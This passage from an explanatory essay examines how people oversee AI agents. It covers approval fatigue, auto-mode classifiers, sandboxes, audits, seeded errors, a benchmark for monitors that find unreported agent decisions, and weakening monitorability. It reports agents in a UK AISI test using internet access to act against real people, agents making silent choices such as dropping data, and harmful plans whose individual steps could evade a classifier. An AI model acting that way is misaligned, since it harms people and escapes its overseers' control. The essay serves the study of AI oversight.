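Auto mode also leaves people to check the quality of the work, because its classifier screens for dangerous actions rather than wrong answers. An agent could write the timetable error from the silent-defect experiment into a project file without the classifier reviewing the edit. Even if the classifier did review it, the error would not be grounds for blocking the edit.

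Someone must also keep measuring the classifier. Anthropic's 52 real cases came partly from employees' refusals. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person" there now uses auto mode. With fewer manual refusals, the company will have fewer examples to test the classifier on, unless it looks for them another way.

### Matching review to the stakes

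Several other designs try to make better use of the attention people have.

| Design | What it asks of people | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review matched to risk | Approve a few consequential actions | The system sorts a dangerous action into the wrong group |
| Sandbox | Decide beforehand what the agent can reach | The agent does bad work inside the sandbox |
| Random audit | Study a sample of finished decisions closely | Harm occurs before the audit |
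| Seeded errors | Do the usual review, with planted mistakes | Real errors differ from the planted ones |
| Own view first | Record a judgment before seeing the AI's | People abandon their view afterwards |
| Decision reporting | Settle the choices that a monitor brings up | The monitor overlooks a choice |

The case for matching review to risk can be put as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *d* the probability that a reviewer catches it, *L* the loss that nobody can undo afterwards, and *c* the cost of the review. Asking a person first is worthwhile if

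*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, a review costs €0.50 and a reviewer catches 17% of wrong actions, as the testers did early on. If a faulty file edit would cost €20 to repair, the expected benefit of reviewing an edit is about a third of a cent, so the review isn't worthwhile. The benefit rises to €8.50 for an email to every customer, where a mistake would cost €50,000. If that email comes after 50 trivial requests and the detection rate has dropped to 5%, the benefit is only €2.50. Needless requests thus waste time and weaken the review of the actions that matter.

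Auto mode applies part of this idea by letting the agent edit project files freely. Sorting the actions correctly is difficult. Yan built a tool that used an AI model to label software tools by their consequences, then simulated "never" rules on a deliberately difficult set. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A label such as "deletes something" does not show whether the user wanted the deletion.

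For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan did not test this veto arrangement. It would spare users many decisions, but a distracted user would let every action through.

### Limiting the damage

A sandbox protects the user even if nobody is paying attention, because the agent cannot reach anything outside it. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Many useful tasks need both.

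Britain's AISI made such an exception when it gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, and the institute paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing. The institute tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring, and reviewed the tests' design, without relying on any one of these measures alone.

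### Audits, planted errors and a first opinion

A random audit estimates how many errors go uncaught. Suppose a bank's system makes 10,000 decisions a month, and an experienced clerk reopens 200 at random and finds four wrong. The best estimate is 200 errors that month, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 500. The audit comes too late for some applicants, but it gives the clerk time to think and shows whether the approvals beforehand are catching errors.

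Anthropic's study of its 1,053 testers was in effect a seeded-error test. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors as a signal that an overseer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Seeded errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. In the visual search experiments, frequent targets had this effect but also caused more false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

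It also proposes that people record their own decision before they see the AI's. That should reduce anchoring, and it shows how often the AI changes someone's mind. In the Greenfields trial, the agent swayed analysts who had already taken a side somewhat less than it swayed analysts in general. But the trial did not assign analysts to form a view first, so those who did may already have been more independent.

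Forming a view first also takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI. This is feasible for a physician making a difficult diagnosis, but not for a programmer reviewing 300 commands. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that designs for satisfaction might remove the feature. They assemble these designs from earlier research but do not test them on people who oversee agents.

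### Finding the decisions an agent did not report

The designs above work poorly when people do not know that the agent made a decision. If an agent drops incomplete records from an analysis and does not mention it, the user has nothing to approve. In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench, a test of whether AI models can find such decisions in software projects. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

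- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a project's description. The monitor must notice which important behaviour in the code the description no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they change five behaviours in the code so that it contradicts the description but still passes its existing tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between programmers and agents, cut off just before the programmer objected to something. The monitor must find the decision that caused the objection.

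In one FeedbackTrace example, an agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. The user noticed the risk, but a monitor could have flagged it first.

Of the eight AI models tested, the best pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of the FeedbackTrace cases when given the original conversation records. With a tool that Sun and colleagues built to group related evidence and link it to its source, the best result rose to 61%. People most need this help on long jobs, but without the tool, the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the third of cases with the shortest records to 42% in the third with the longest.

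The eight models did not include the strongest of late 2026, so current ones may do better. Sun and colleagues also connected their tool to Codex for five research tasks based on known problems. In one, the plan did not specify whether to optimise for accuracy or for recall, the share of relevant cases found. With the tool, Codex asked the user which to optimise for, and the user chose accuracy. Codex disclosed none of the five problems without the tool. Five chosen cases cannot show how often the tool would work, or whether users would decide well once asked.

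Even so, this approach can alert people to choices they haven't noticed, which the other designs don't do. The Greenfields analysts, for example, needed someone to tell them they had a choice. A monitor that did so would return a planning decision to the person. A question about one important choice is also easier to take seriously than the fiftieth request to run a command.

### Using AI to watch AI

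Auto mode and AgentMonBench both rely on one AI system to check another. Such checks work only if the agent leaves evidence that a monitor can interpret. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, and notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

In December 2026, AISI reported that this evidence is getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make AI systems monitorable as the institute tested new models before release. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

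AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that a monitor typically reviews both an agent's actions and its written reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor that relies on it loses more than auto mode's classifier, which never receives it. But if each step of a harmful plan looks harmless, the classifier could miss a plan that the reasoning might have revealed. Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

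The published miss rate of 17% also applies only to the agents of early 2026, and a newer agent might fail in ways that the classifier does not recognise. If the agent and its monitor are similar models, they may also share blind spots, so the monitor could miss the agent's mistakes. People would then have to audit a sample of the actions the monitor allowed, because any harmful ones it missed would be among them.

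### Two positions on what people need

Anthropic argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Its February study, summarized in *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), concluded that policymakers should make sure people can intervene effectively. Its evidence is that experienced users let the agent run more but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic also found that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle, and described the growth in autonomy as a gradual build-up of trust. On this view, a rule requiring one way of working would preserve approvals that users had stopped reading.

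Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes people's ability to intervene. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training could therefore produce more of these summaries, which would make the next review even weaker. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses for thought at important moments. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular work without AI, and to drop productivity targets that penalize careful review.

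The two sides agree that approval fatigue is real and that human attention should be saved for consequential actions. Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Neither position supports a law that merely requires a signature on each decision.

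Anthropic differs from Mitchell and colleagues on what happens to overseers who use agents for months or years. If Anthropic is right that experience teaches people when to step in, good tools for stopping and redirecting the agent will be enough. But on Mitchell and colleagues' view, overseers will gradually lose the ability to tell when to use those tools.

The evidence does not settle this. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% happened within one session, so it shows fatigue, not a lasting loss of skill. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a study of over 11,000 reviews of agents' code. As people used the agents longer, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and written comments fell by 22%. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have needed fewer comments. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors lose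 skill at all.

A longer experiment could help decide between the two positions. A company could randomly assign its programmers to two groups that both use auto mode for a year. One group would use it as it is, while the other would also do regular unaided work, take enforced breaks and give their own opinion first on important choices. At the start and the end, everyone would review the same mixture of sound code, silent defects and overreach without AI help. If both groups caught as many errors as before, programmers would have kept their ability to intervene without special support. If only the supported group did, Mitchell and colleagues would have a strong case for requiring that support. If both groups got worse, the company would have to rely more on sandboxes and automatic checks, and keep agents away from decisions that these measures can't make safe.
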